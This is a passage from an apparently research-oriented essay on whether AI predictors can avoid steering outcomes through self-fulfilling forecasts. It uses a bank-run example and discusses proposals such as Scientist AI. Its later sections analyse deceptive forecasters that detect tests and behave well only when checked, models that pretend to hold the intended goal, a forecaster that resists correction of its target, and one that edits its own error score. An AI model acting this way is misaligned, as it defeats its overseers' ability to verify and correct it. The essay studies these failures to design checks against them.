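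$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.575,$$

and when the newspaper prints 0.575, the depositors run. This forecaster has no incentive to cause the failure, but it causes one anyway. Hudson and Treutlein themselves note that nobody knows how to train for consequence-blindness, and that it is unlikely to arise by default. A set of past events that the predictor couldn't affect fits blind and aware predictors equally well.

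### Two counterfactual predictors

Predicting the sealed world looks like the most practical option, because developers can approximate it by sealing a few reports at random and training only on those. But this can fail when there is more than one predictor.

Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual predictor and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each predictor assumes nobody will see its own answer but expects people to see the other's. In the bank example, suppose two newspapers each have such a predictor. If the first expects the second to publish 0.30, it predicts calm depositors and reports 0.20. The second, expecting 0.20, also reports 0.20. But if each expects the other to publish 0.95, both report 0.95, and both are right. The only pairs of reports that are best responses to each other are 0.20 with 0.20 and 0.95 with 0.95. These are the original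 fixed points, although neither predictor takes its own influence into account.

Asking the predictor to imagine that it doesn't exist has a similar flaw. In that world, people who want an important question answered would presumably build another predictor and ask that one. Its answer would affect the outcome, so the original predictor would have to predict that answer too. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the predictor would have to imagine a world where such predictors can't exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, and it isn't clear what such a world would exclude, since people and markets also make forecasts. Sealing an answer can also fail in ordinary use. If operators want a sealed answer, they may ask the same question again in other words, and the second answer then affects the outcome they use to train the predictor on the first.

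### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig has a more basic objection to asking about the sealed world. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption "I never learn this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig accepts that reports influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but wants to remove the predictor's choice between fixed points. Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities, picked out by a rule specified in advance.

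Let $f(C)$ be the chance of failure if the forecaster publishes the set $C$. The forecaster should report the smallest set for which

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

The subsets are included because readers may narrow the set down and act on part of it. The set should contain every probability that could result from acting on some part of it, and nothing else. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about order-preserving functions, guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

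We can work this out for the bank. Treat the empty set as a refusal to answer, with the same effect as a sealed report, so $f(\varnothing) = 0.30$. Assume too that any set of values below 0.5 calms the depositors. Starting with nothing and adding the results at each step gives

$$\varnothing \;\to\; \{0.30\} \;\to\; \{0.20,\, 0.30\} \;\to\; \{0.20,\, 0.30\}.$$

The forecaster reports a 0.20 or 0.30 chance of failure, and the bank benefits from the reassurance. This answer is attractive, but the forecaster didn't choose it.

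The result depends heavily on what would happen if the predictor reported nothing. If depositors took a refusal to answer as a bad sign and ran, so that $f(\varnothing) = 0.95$, the same rule would give the single value 0.95. Like retraining, the rule works from a starting point, in this case the outcome without a report, so it can miss fixed points elsewhere, as it misses 0.95 in the original example. Heitzig acknowledges this and offers a variant that includes every fixed point, but for the bank that set would contain at least 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95, which would be of little use to a depositor. The proposal also takes the estimates $f(C)$ as given, and a predictor optimizing for a particular result could still bias them.

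### Does a predictor need a model of itself?

The reasoning so far about choosing between fixed points assumes a predictor that knows the published report is its own. A predictor without this knowledge might be safe by default. John Maxwell defended this view in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a response to Abram Demski's story about a powerful predictor called the Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell's predictor is "dualist" because it treats the Predict-O-Matic, which its world model may include, like any other object. Maxwell thought that the system would need special code to give it an "ego" before it could recognize that machine as itself. He also argued that the system can't use its own prediction as an input, because it hasn't made the prediction yet.

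Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. If a predictor has to model itself at all, it is simpler to use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor in its world model than to store the information twice. This sharing is the ego that Maxwell described. Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the model being trained, and that a network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. They didn't agree, and who is right probably depends on how much information about the predictor is in the data.

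Lukas Finnveden raised an objection that doesn't depend on simplicity. If developers train a predictor on data that its predictions affect, training will select for models that find fixed points, since their predictions come true. Finnveden agreed that this probably won't happen if the developers train only on data that the predictor can't affect and then stop training. Whether they train this way seems more important than whether the network has an ego, and it is also easier to check.

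Demski pointed out that a fixed point can emerge even if nobody looks for one. Suppose someone often asks the predictor what they will do next, and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the regularity, and the two settle into a pattern. If the predictor anticipates this process, it may report the eventual pattern from the start.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell conceded much of this. To find self-fulfilling prophecies, a predictor only needs to believe that some very reliable predictor exists. Suppose our forecaster is writing a story about next month in which a trusted newspaper publishes a forecast about the bank. If the newspaper's forecast is 0.30, the depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 0.20, so the forecast is wrong. Since the newspaper is supposed to be reliable,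 the forecaster changes its forecast in the story to 0.20, which matches the chance of failure. A published forecast of 0.95 would also match the chance of failure it produces. The forecaster has found these fixed points without knowing that the newspaper's forecasts are its own.

Maxwell suggests asking for predictions conditional on people ignoring this predictor and any others. That leads back to the sealed world, with the difficulties that Heitzig, Hudson and Treutlein describe.

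### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed current proposal for a predictor that is indifferent to consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a system that explains data and answers questions, with no goals that could drive actions. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act). They propose increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

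In Bengio and colleagues' formal version, the predictor approximates the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing a fixed set of data. Before training, a separate process rewrites the data to distinguish established facts from things people said. A newspaper's claim that a bank is sound would become "the newspaper said on this date that the bank is sound". The rewriting is supposed to teach the predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

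The training gets no feedback from the effects of deployed reports, a property called consequence-invariance. This rules out the retraining loop that took the bank forecaster from 0.60 to 0.95. But consequence-invariance is a property of the training process, and it doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness, which is a property of how the trained system chooses. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further argument that the trained predictor is safe. They reason that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. Such patterns should be rare among possible predictors, and training gives no direct signal that favours them. They prove that dangerous predictors are improbable, given assumptions about training and about how rare these patterns are.

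That argument doesn't cover the bank. It applies to harms that require many coordinated departures from the honest answer, but here a single report is enough, and 0.95 is itself an honest answer once the newspaper has printed it. Protection has to come from another part of the design, a guardrail that estimates the harm from releasing each answer and compares it with the harm from staying silent. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. If the harm is the bank's failure, publishing 0.95 changes the log-odds by

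$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 3.79,$$

while publishing 0.20 changes them by about −0.54. With a threshold of 1, for instance, the guardrail would block the first report and release the second.

This division of labour looks sensible because code that people can inspect, rather than the predictor, determines which effects are acceptable. But somebody has to decide in advance that a bank failure counts as harm, and the guardrail chooses between fixed points only when one is harmful enough to block. According to Heitzig, the programme currently leaves the remaining choice to audited human judgement, and its publications don't all ask the predictor the same question. Fornasiere and colleagues favour questions about a world in which the answer has no effect, which gives 0.30 for the bank, while Bengio and colleagues ask what will happen once someone has read the answer.

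LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, states that its formal case depends on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer checks those forecasts against safety thresholds before allowing the installation.

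## Does the agent–environment split hold for a predictor inside the world?

So far we have mostly ignored the fact that the bank forecaster is a physical computer. We have separated it from the bank, the record and the depositors, but no such boundary exists physically. The lack of a boundary causes problems with the forecaster's hardware, its size and its predictions about itself, and a remedy for one of these may not help with the others.

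### Hardware, size and self-prediction

A Cartesian world model keeps environment states $E$ and internal states $I$ in separate sets. But if an environment state $e$ describes the whole physical world, it already includes the chips in the forecaster's memory, and some function $i = m(e)$ gives the internal state. The two states then can't vary independently, and the physical laws that determine the next environment state also determine what the chips will hold. In the seven-part model, an action could reset the error score only through an observation. In the physical world, a technician could tamper with the score without any observation by swapping the chips, and so could a forecaster that can overwrite its own disk.

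The forecaster is also smaller than its world, as Demski and Garrabrant stress. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ states, so it can't have a different state for every state of a world with more than $n$ bits. Log loss is no harder to define as a result, because it needs only the report and the outcome, but a low loss is harder to guarantee. Suppose a predictor averages over many hypotheses and gives weight $w$ to the true one, $\mu$. Its average $\xi$ gives any data $x$ a probability of at least $w\mu(x)$, so

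$$-\ln \xi(x) \le -\ln \mu(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

If $w$ is one in a thousand, the predictor's total extra loss is at most about 6.9, however many forecasts it makes. If the truth isn't among its hypotheses, $w$ is zero and there is no bound. The requirement that the truth have some weight is called the grain-of-truth property. Meulemans and colleagues say it is notoriously hard to satisfy with a large set of hypotheses when the world contains other agents that also make predictions. It is easier to satisfy for a forecaster that only has to consider four kinds of bank. That forecaster needs three numbers to specify their probabilities, and can leave out the rest of the world, as long as that doesn't affect the bank.

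Finally, the forecaster may model itself, and then it also has to predict its own report. If it becomes certain what it will report, the probability of failure given any other report is undefined, for the reason we saw with Emmy. If it isn't certain, it may treat its report as evidence about the bank, which matters even when the report stays sealed.

### When the predictor finds out

Xu and Hubinger raise the unreality of the boundary as a major problem with their own model, and ask what an agent will do when it discovers this. Take the structural forecaster, which aims to have a decision function $d$ close to a target $\tau$ and so has no reason to interfere with the bank. Now suppose it comes to see itself as the entire universe. Its decision function becomes a physical fact about a machine, which we can write as a function $d_e$ of the environment state, and its objective becomes

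$$U(e) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tau(i) \,\|\, d_e(i))\big].$$

This is a utility function over environment states, like the paperclip maximiser's. If the forecaster cares at all about next month, it now has a reason to stop its designers from correcting the target. Xu and Hubinger also worry that an agent might start to see becoming a different type of agent as one of its available actions.

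Xu and Hubinger reply that people once thought of themselves as separate from their environment, learned that they were made of atoms, and were still able to act, so AIs might be equally robust. This is reasonable evidence that an agent could keep functioning after such a discovery, but weak evidence that it would keep its objective. Nobody had defined human aims in terms of a formal line between a decision function and everything else, so the discovery had no such definition to break. The safety of the structural forecaster does depend on that line. Xu and Hubinger accept that there may be undesirable effects even if the agent goes on acting.

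Another of their examples may be more helpful. Alice has a utility function over states of a three-dimensional world, then learns that the world has four dimensions. Her utility function isn't defined for four-dimensional states, so she may have to work out afresh what to value. On this view, her utilities were conditional on the world having three dimensions. A forecaster's objective could likewise be conditional on a boundary between the forecaster and the world. The forecaster then wouldn't start valuing states of the environment. But the condition is false from the start for a physical computer, so somebody would have to decide what the forecaster should aim at in that case.

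### Frames and deterministic physics

According to Rohin Shah, Cartesian frames take choice as fundamental, so we can't apply them directly to deterministic physical laws. They describe what agency looks like from the inside. We can see why this matters by trying to apply them anyway. Given its program and its inputs, the forecaster's computer will print one number. If that number is 0.95, the published frame has a single row:

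$$\begin{array}{c|cccc} & \text{sound} & \text{reassurable} & \text{panicky} & \text{doomed} \\ \hline 0.95 & 95S & 95F & 95F & 95F \end{array}$$

If the frame has only one row, no column can contain both failure and survival, so the environment alone determines whether the bank fails. A forecaster modeled with one row therefore passes the test for having no effect on a bank vulnerable to panic, even if its report is about to ruin that bank.

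To get the other rows, we have to ask what would have happened if the computer had printed something else. The answer depends on what we imagine changing. Suppose two newspapers run the same forecasting program, and a bank fails if either prints 0.5 or more. If we imagine changing only the number one newspaper prints, that newspaper can make the bank fail but can't prevent it from failing, because the other newspaper may print 0.95. If we imagine changing the program, both numbers change together, so the program controls whether the bank fails.

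Garrabrant answers the complaint that boundaries aren't real by saying that we don't have to find a real one, since the same possible worlds support many frames. That seems a good defence of the mathematics, but it makes things harder for anyone who wants a single statement to check. Shah describes a game in which either of two players can press a button. Each player alone can ensure that it gets pressed but can't prevent it, while together they control whether it gets pressed. If the worlds record only whether somebody pressed the button, we can't recover the team's frame from the two players' frames, because neither player's frame rules out a third person who could also press it.

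The newspapers are in the same position as the players. An auditor could correctly find that neither newspaper alone controls whether the panicky bank fails, but miss that the two together control it. So true claims about each part of a system may not establish the claim we want about the whole.

### The physicalistic model

Other researchers put the agent inside the model from the beginning. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an environment with a hidden state $s$, which includes information about the agent that the agent itself can't access. For a single decision, the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, its action $a$ and its next observation $o$ have the form

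$$P(s, a, o) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(o \mid s, a).$$

The middle factor is the agent's model of itself. It describes how the agent believes its own action depends on the state of the world, so an action can be evidence about the world as well as a way of changing it. With repeated decisions, each action and observation may depend on the hidden state and on all earlier actions and observations.

The model must give every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state to keep conditional probabilities defined. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the agent's model of itself is wrong in one respect. They also note that the environment might modify the agent, which might then not act as planned. They require the model to be accurate only in the ways relevant to the agent.

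When actions are evidence about the hidden state $s$, "expected utility" is ambiguous. Evidential decision theory uses $P(o \mid a)$, which updates beliefs about $s$ on the action. Causal decision theory uses $P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$, which treats the action as an outside intervention and leaves those beliefs at $P(s)$. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. An evidential agent therefore refuses to pet the kitten, while a causal agent pets it.

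The same thing can happen to a forecaster with a sealed report. Suppose it believes that its machinery responds to signs of trouble that it can't otherwise detect. It expects to seal a report of 0.5 or more for half of the banks that will fail, but for only one in seven of those that will survive. The chance of failure is then

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.10} = 0.60 \text{ given a high report,} \qquad \frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.60} = 0.20 \text{ given a low one.}$$

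| Decision rule | Best sealed report | Loss the forecaster expects | Average loss if it always seals this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Evidential | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.639 |

The evidential forecaster seals 0.20 because doing so would be evidence that the bank is more predictable. Its report has no effect on the bank, but log loss still doesn't reward honesty, because the forecaster's estimate of the chance of failure changes with the report it considers. The mistake might not last, since a forecaster that learned from its own record would notice that it always sealed 0.20, conclude that a low report was no longer evidence of anything, and move to 0.30.

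With repeated decisions, evidential decision theory has one version that updates only on the agent's next action and another that updates on its whole future policy. Suppose that, before meeting any kittens, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent using the policy version sees that it wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health and skips the doctor, while one using the action version goes to the doctor. Causal decision theory has only one version, because intervening on later actions provides no further evidence. A forecaster that will make sealed reports for a year could therefore follow any of three different rules with the same loss function.

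In this model, we can write only prediction objectives that depend on observations, because the utility function takes nothing else as input. If the regulator's entry repeats the sealed report beside the outcome, we can compute log loss from the entry, which gives the record objective from earlier. For a single decision, utilities must lie between 0 and 1, so we have to rule out reports that could have infinite loss and then rescale. The bank objective would need a utility function over the hidden state, and the structural objective would need one over policies. A complete statement of an objective must also specify the decision rule.

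### Physics without an observer

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, want to replace the Cartesian picture entirely. They object that the laws of physics give no observer a special role, so a hypothesis needs additional "bridge rules" to predict an agent's observations. These rules locate the agent and translate physical states into, say, the pixels of its camera. They make hypotheses more complex, and they mislead an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. For example, somebody may throw a towel over the camera and turn every pixel black. This is a very simple event from the agent's point of view, so it adds little complexity to suppose that the world behaves differently afterwards.

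Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers an alternative in which hypotheses are joint beliefs about physical states and the outputs of computer programs. A construction called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running, including the inputs on which it is running the agent's own program. This locates the agent without bridge rules. The beliefs are "infra-Bayesian", which roughly means that the agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. The agent's loss depends on which programs are running and what they output.

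Prediction objectives fit this framework fairly well. Kosoy and Appel's "selfish" agent has a loss that depends on its own history of actions and observations, so we could use the log loss of each report against the record. They also define losses over states that the agent never observes, using a program that specifies how those states develop. We could write the bank objective this way if we had such a program for banks.

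However, the original version has the serious problem that it implies a "monotonicity principle", under which running more programs can never make things worse. If a selfish agent has several copies, its loss is the lowest loss among them. Suppose two copies of the forecaster, distinguished by their serial numbers, seal reports of 0.01 and 0.99 about the same bank. Whatever happens to the bank, one copy has a loss of 0.010, and only that loss counts. This kind of accuracy objective therefore rewards covering every possibility instead of forecasting well.

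Kosoy and Appel themselves find the monotonicity principle odd and hope to generalise the theory. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism with some reasonable extra assumptions, so the problem isn't confined to physicalism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that don't require the principle.

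Kosoy and Appel also prove that their theory gives the same loss as the Cartesian one under certain assumptions. Among other things, these assumptions prevent anyone from using a computer to simulate the agent on a history other than its real past. For the bank forecaster, this suggests that the ordinary split is reasonable as long as nobody is running its program elsewhere. An editor who tests the program on hypothetical banks before publishing would violate this condition.

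### Predicting one's own reports

In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, a hypothesis is a whole "universe", a probability distribution over sequences of the agent's actions and observations. The agent's average over universes, $\rho$, contains a self-model and an environment model:

$$\rho(a_t \mid \text{history}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho(o_t \mid \text{history}, a_t).$$

To choose well, the agent replaces the self-model with the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. It reasons evidentially. One reason Meulemans and colleagues give is that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

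Such an agent needs a grain of truth about a universe that contains itself and other agents like it. If we add one agent's policy to a second agent's hypotheses, the second agent's best policy may change. Adding that new policy to the first agent's hypotheses may then change the first agent's policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor exists for which this process has a fixed point. The programs among its hypotheses can consult the predictor, and its predictions remain consistent with what those programs do. The predictor is an idealisation, but it shows that self-prediction need not be contradictory.

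Rewards are part of what the agent observes, so the natural prediction objective is again accuracy against a record. But the theory also contains a second predictor, $\rho$ itself. If the truth has weight $w$, $\rho$'s extra loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$, although $\rho$ doesn't choose its forecasts to score well. Meulemans and colleagues compare $\rho$ to a foundation model trained to predict the next token. If the comparison is right, such a model's accuracy comes from how it forms its predictions, and it needn't aim for accuracy.

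Sealing the report may not be enough to make an agent that plans with $\rho$ safe. Suppose an identical copy of the forecaster receives the same question and publishes its answer. A causal forecaster treats the copy's answer as fixed. An evidential forecaster calculates that if it seals 0.95, the copy will publish 0.95 and the bank will probably fail, which gives an expected loss of 0.199, compared with 0.500 if it seals 0.20. So it seals 0.95, the copy publishes 0.95, and the depositors run on the bank.

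The objective is also hard to check. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response. For example, the agent may believe that acting differently would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and it never tests this belief because it never acts differently. Without a restriction on the forecaster's prior beliefs, "the forecaster maximises its expected accuracy" therefore rules out no behaviour, which is the same defect the brick's objective has.

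### Which part of a language model system is the predictor?

In deployed systems, engineers draw some of the boundaries. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language model agents as a learned predictive core connected to ordinary software. The core produces text, including plans and requests to use tools. The software builds the prompts, stores memories, runs the tools, enforces permissions and determines when the agent stops. The location of this "cut" between core and software is a design decision, and the paper makes no metaphysical claim about minds.

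The "predictor" in a stated objective could be a single forward pass (one run of the network, which gives probabilities for the next token), the weights, or the model together with its tools.

| Taken as the predictor | Its report | What the report can affect | A possible accuracy objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Probabilities for one token | The rest of the text | Low log loss on that token |
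| The weights | A function from prompts to probabilities | Which prompts people write | Low average divergence from a target |
| The model with its tools | A finished forecast | Readers, files, possibly the record | Low log loss on the bank or the record |

Even the objective for a single forward pass is ambiguous. When a model generates text, the software usually draws the next token at random from the probabilities the model reports. If that token is the outcome, every report is correct. With two possible tokens, a report of 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.611 and a report of 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0, so minimizing expected loss would mean putting all the probability on one token. If the outcome is instead what a human author would have written next, the report can't affect it, and an honest report again has the lowest expected loss.

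What counts as tampering also depends on which part of the system we call the predictor. Suppose the software keeps the forecaster's notes in a file. If the predictor is only the learned core, the file is part of its environment, and editing it is an action on the outside world. If the predictor is the whole system, the file is part of its memory, and editing it is closer to changing its own internal state. If the forecaster deleted a bad error score from the file, two observers could therefore disagree about whether it had interfered with its environment.

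The cut also moves over time. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use. The model then learns when to use a tool, what to remember and when to stop, all of which the surrounding software used to determine. The interface between them can stay the same. So the statement "the model only predicts, and the software decides what to do" could be roughly true of one version and false of the next. This may be hard for outsiders to notice, because companies increasingly sell the model and its software as a single product that hides the boundary between them.

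## Can the stated objective be checked in a trained model?

After we decide which part of a system is the predictor and state its objective, we still need evidence that the trained system has that objective. We can observe its behaviour, reason about what its training favours, or examine its internals. Observing behaviour is easiest, but it rules out fewer other objectives than we might hope.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

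An appendix to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that we usually can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether its objective concerns the environment, its observations, its internal states or its actions. Any agent can be described as a list of what it would do for each observation and internal state. Under fairly mild assumptions, which Xu and Hubinger don't specify exactly, we can construct utility functions of several types that all lead to the same list.

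Suppose the bank forecaster seals a report of 0.30. We can construct an objective that gives utility 1 to the act of reporting 0.30, to an envelope containing 0.30, to a record entry showing a report of 0.30, or to a memory of having reported 0.30. These four objectives are of different types, and each explains the report, but none concerns accuracy. If the forecaster gives different numbers for different banks, a utility function over actions alone no longer explains its reports. The other three still do if we replace 0.30 with the number this forecaster would give for the bank in question.

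Xu and Hubinger use a human example, Alice, to show that different objectives can produce exactly the same behavior. Alice seems to care about the world itself because she refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. But she learns about the world only through her observations, so she could instead care only about observations and intensely dislike observing herself enter the simulation. She also won't take drugs to make herself happy, so a version of Alice who cares only about internal states must hate the state of having decided to take them. Alice would die for someone she loves, so a version who cares about internal states and actions together must get immense utility from attempting a rescue when she believes that person is in danger.

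Behaviour can sometimes rule out a type. Suppose the whole environment is a single switch, and the agent can flip it or leave it alone. If an optimal agent always flips it, its utility can't depend only on the switch's position, because it would have to prefer on to off and also off to on. The argument needs the assumption that no two histories are equally good, as was conceded in reply to a commenter who pointed out that an agent indifferent to everything is optimal whatever it does.

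Xu and Hubinger allow utility to depend on time, which creates another gap. If the switch starts on, an agent that wants it off at odd steps and on at even steps will flip it at every step. We can exclude this agent only by also running it with the switch initially off, since watching a single run for longer wouldn't help.

Xu and Hubinger choose the simplest of the remaining descriptions. They compare this to classifying automata, which are simple mathematical models of computers. Any nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next steps, has a deterministic equivalent, though usually a far larger one. We call a machine nondeterministic when that description is simpler. Similarly, we call Alice environment-based because that description needs no special clauses about simulations or drugs.

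This is a sensible way to talk about Alice, but it doesn't settle every case. A thermostat's sensor readings correspond one-to-one with its internal states, so an objective about the readings is as simple as one about the states. The same is true of a forecaster whose regulator never makes mistakes, since the bank and the record then always agree. Xu and Hubinger also say they don't know the right measure of complexity. They conclude that an agent's type is a fact about its mechanism, specifically how it represents its own situation, and that we have to look inside the agent to find it.

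They do note that changing the maps between the parts of the model could distinguish some agents that otherwise behave alike. Suppose we tell the forecaster that the regulator's record now misses one failure in ten. If the report is sealed, a forecaster that predicts whether the bank fails should stay at 0.30, while one that predicts whether the record shows a failure should move to 0.27. We see this difference in behaviour only if we intervene.

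### A test with two banks

We can design such a test for the objectives that matter most in the bank example. On sealed reports every candidate gives 0.30, so those cases only test whether the forecaster is competent. We learn more by publishing the report and then changing the mix of banks.

In the modified case, the bank is sound with probability 0.05, reassurable with probability 0.10, panicky with probability 0.83 and doomed with probability 0.02. If the report is sealed, the chance of failure is $0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12$. After a published report below 0.5 it is 0.02, and after a higher one it is still 0.95. The expected log loss at the lower fixed point is

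$$-0.02\ln 0.02 - 0.98\ln 0.98 \approx 0.098,$$

which is less than the 0.199 at the higher one. So a forecaster that minimises its loss should now publish the reassuring report.

| Forecaster | Original, sealed | Original, published | Modified, sealed | Modified, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises expected log loss | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Reports the probability it believes | 0.30 | 0.20 or 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 or 0.95 |
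| Predicts the sealed world | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Consequence-blind, expects readers to see a low report | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Only the forecaster that predicts the sealed world would publish 0.30 in the original case. Both the loss minimiser and the truthful reporter could publish 0.95, so we need the modified case to tell them apart. There, a truthful reporter that always chooses the higher fixed point would publish 0.95 again, while a loss minimiser would switch to 0.02.

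We can also predict where the switch should occur. If we gradually replace doomed banks with panicky ones, the loss minimiser should keep publishing 0.95 until the share of doomed banks falls below 0.05, because a 5% chance is as predictable as a 95% chance. A forecaster whose objective was to save banks would publish the lower number throughout.

Even this isn't conclusive, because a truthful reporter might always choose the fixed point nearest to certainty, and it would then match the loss minimiser in every row of the experiment. To separate the two, we need depositors who respond smoothly, as in the example by Oesterheld and colleagues. There the loss minimiser exaggerates, reporting about 0.97 when the resulting chance of a run is 0.94, whereas a truthful reporter still reports a fixed point, whichever one it chooses.

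The forecaster may also have published 0.30 innocently, because its world model leaves out the fact that depositors read newspapers. We can check by asking it, without publishing its answer, about a bank for which another forecaster has just published 0.95. If it answers 0.95, it accounts for how depositors react. It may still not account for the fact that the newspaper will report its own forecast, so we should ask about that separately.

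The more serious problem is a forecaster that can recognise the test. If its objective is to influence banks and also pass the test, it can publish 0.30 whenever it detects signs of an experiment and 0.95 when the newspaper is real. Random checks help only if it can't tell which reports we will check. In that case, if we check 1% of its published reports and it distorts 50 of them, we have about a 40% chance of catching it.

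Hubinger and colleagues give further reasons to distrust such checks. A deceptive model might need only one output to cause a catastrophe, or might find another unmonitored way to act. It might also gamble on not being caught. We also have no ground truth against which to check a model's counterfactual predictions. For example, once the newspaper has printed a report about a bank, nobody can observe what the bank would have done had the report stayed sealed.

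So the results of the test are lopsided. A forecaster that publishes 0.95 and then 0.02 gives us fairly good evidence of loss minimisation, because it has little reason to fake this. A forecaster that publishes 0.30 and then 0.12 gives us weaker evidence that it predicts the sealed world. (Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour, either. A language model may take a contrived scenario for a puzzle in which it is supposed to misbehave.)

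### Changing what the report affects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If we change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it starts choosing left.

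The bank test fits this definition, but we are worried about influence, not adaptation alone, since every competent forecaster changes its report when the bank changes. To isolate influence, we should change only the effect of an alarming report. If such a report raises the chance of failure only to 0.75, the loss minimiser's report moves from 0.95 to 0.20, while the forecaster of the sealed world still reports 0.30.

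Kenton and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. To find out whether the mouse values being on the right, we make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, it valued the position only as a means to the cheese.

We can use the same idea to distinguish the bank objective from the record objective. Suppose we tell the forecaster that this month the clerk will fill in the record by tossing a coin. If its objective is a low loss against the record, it should publish 0.50, the best report about a coin, but if its objective is a low loss against the bank, it should still publish 0.95. If we then restore the record but tell the forecaster that its own error score will be random, all reports become equally good for a forecaster whose only objective is that score.

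Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions and objectives, but the proof assumes that every agent in the system chooses the best response in every situation and that we can make the agent aware of each change. These assumptions are strong for a trained network. If the forecaster ignores what we tell it about the clerk, it may not care about the record, or it may not believe us.

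They point out a related problem with systems that no longer learn. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't. The same applies to most reinforcement learning policies, since they change only if developers retrain them. A language model with fixed weights can still respond to a description in its prompt. If we retrain it instead, we are testing the training process and the network together, and retraining can settle at 0.95 without the network comparing two fixed points.

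Rajcic and Søgaard criticise a behavioural measure that counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that optimising some goal predicts what it does. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so a random walk is indistinguishable from an optimal search. The same problem arises in the sealed bank case, where a forecaster that wants banks to fail can do nothing about it because its report is in an envelope. We therefore can't tell whether it wants this from its sealed forecasts, even if we have thousands of accurate ones.

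The measurement becomes hard when agents influence one another. If two mice choose at the same time and each cares what the other does, we need a theory of how each models the other before we can say what either is aiming for. Methods for solving such problems need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Two newspapers, each with its own forecaster, would pose the same difficulty.

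### What does training favour?

Even if a model's behaviour is consistent with several objectives, training might make one of them much more likely. When all the training cases are like sealed reports, every candidate objective has the same training loss. Which one the model learns then depends on the training process's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find some solutions before others.

Hubinger and colleagues think that this bias favors prediction more than most other goals. They consider three ways a model could come to predict well in training. It might store the goal of prediction in its weights. It might store only a pointer to that goal and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the goal involves. Or it might have a different goal and predict well for now because doing so serves that goal.

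The argument for expecting the deceptive model is that its goal can be very simple, while the goal of satisfying human preferences is complicated to specify even for a system that knows everything about the world. A training process that favours simplicity might therefore prefer an agent that has a simple goal of its own and learns to say what its overseers want to hear. A similar problem arises if a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal early in training. It may understand the training process before those substitutes have become the intended goal, and from then on it has a reason to pretend that they have.

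Prediction is different because almost all the difficulty lies in modelling the world, which both the honest model and the deceptive one must do anyway. The instruction to minimise log loss is very short. But the model also needs to specify its camera. The simplest camera is probably the one a general inductor uses, which carries a risk of anthropic capture. Restricting the camera to real physical sources requires extra information.

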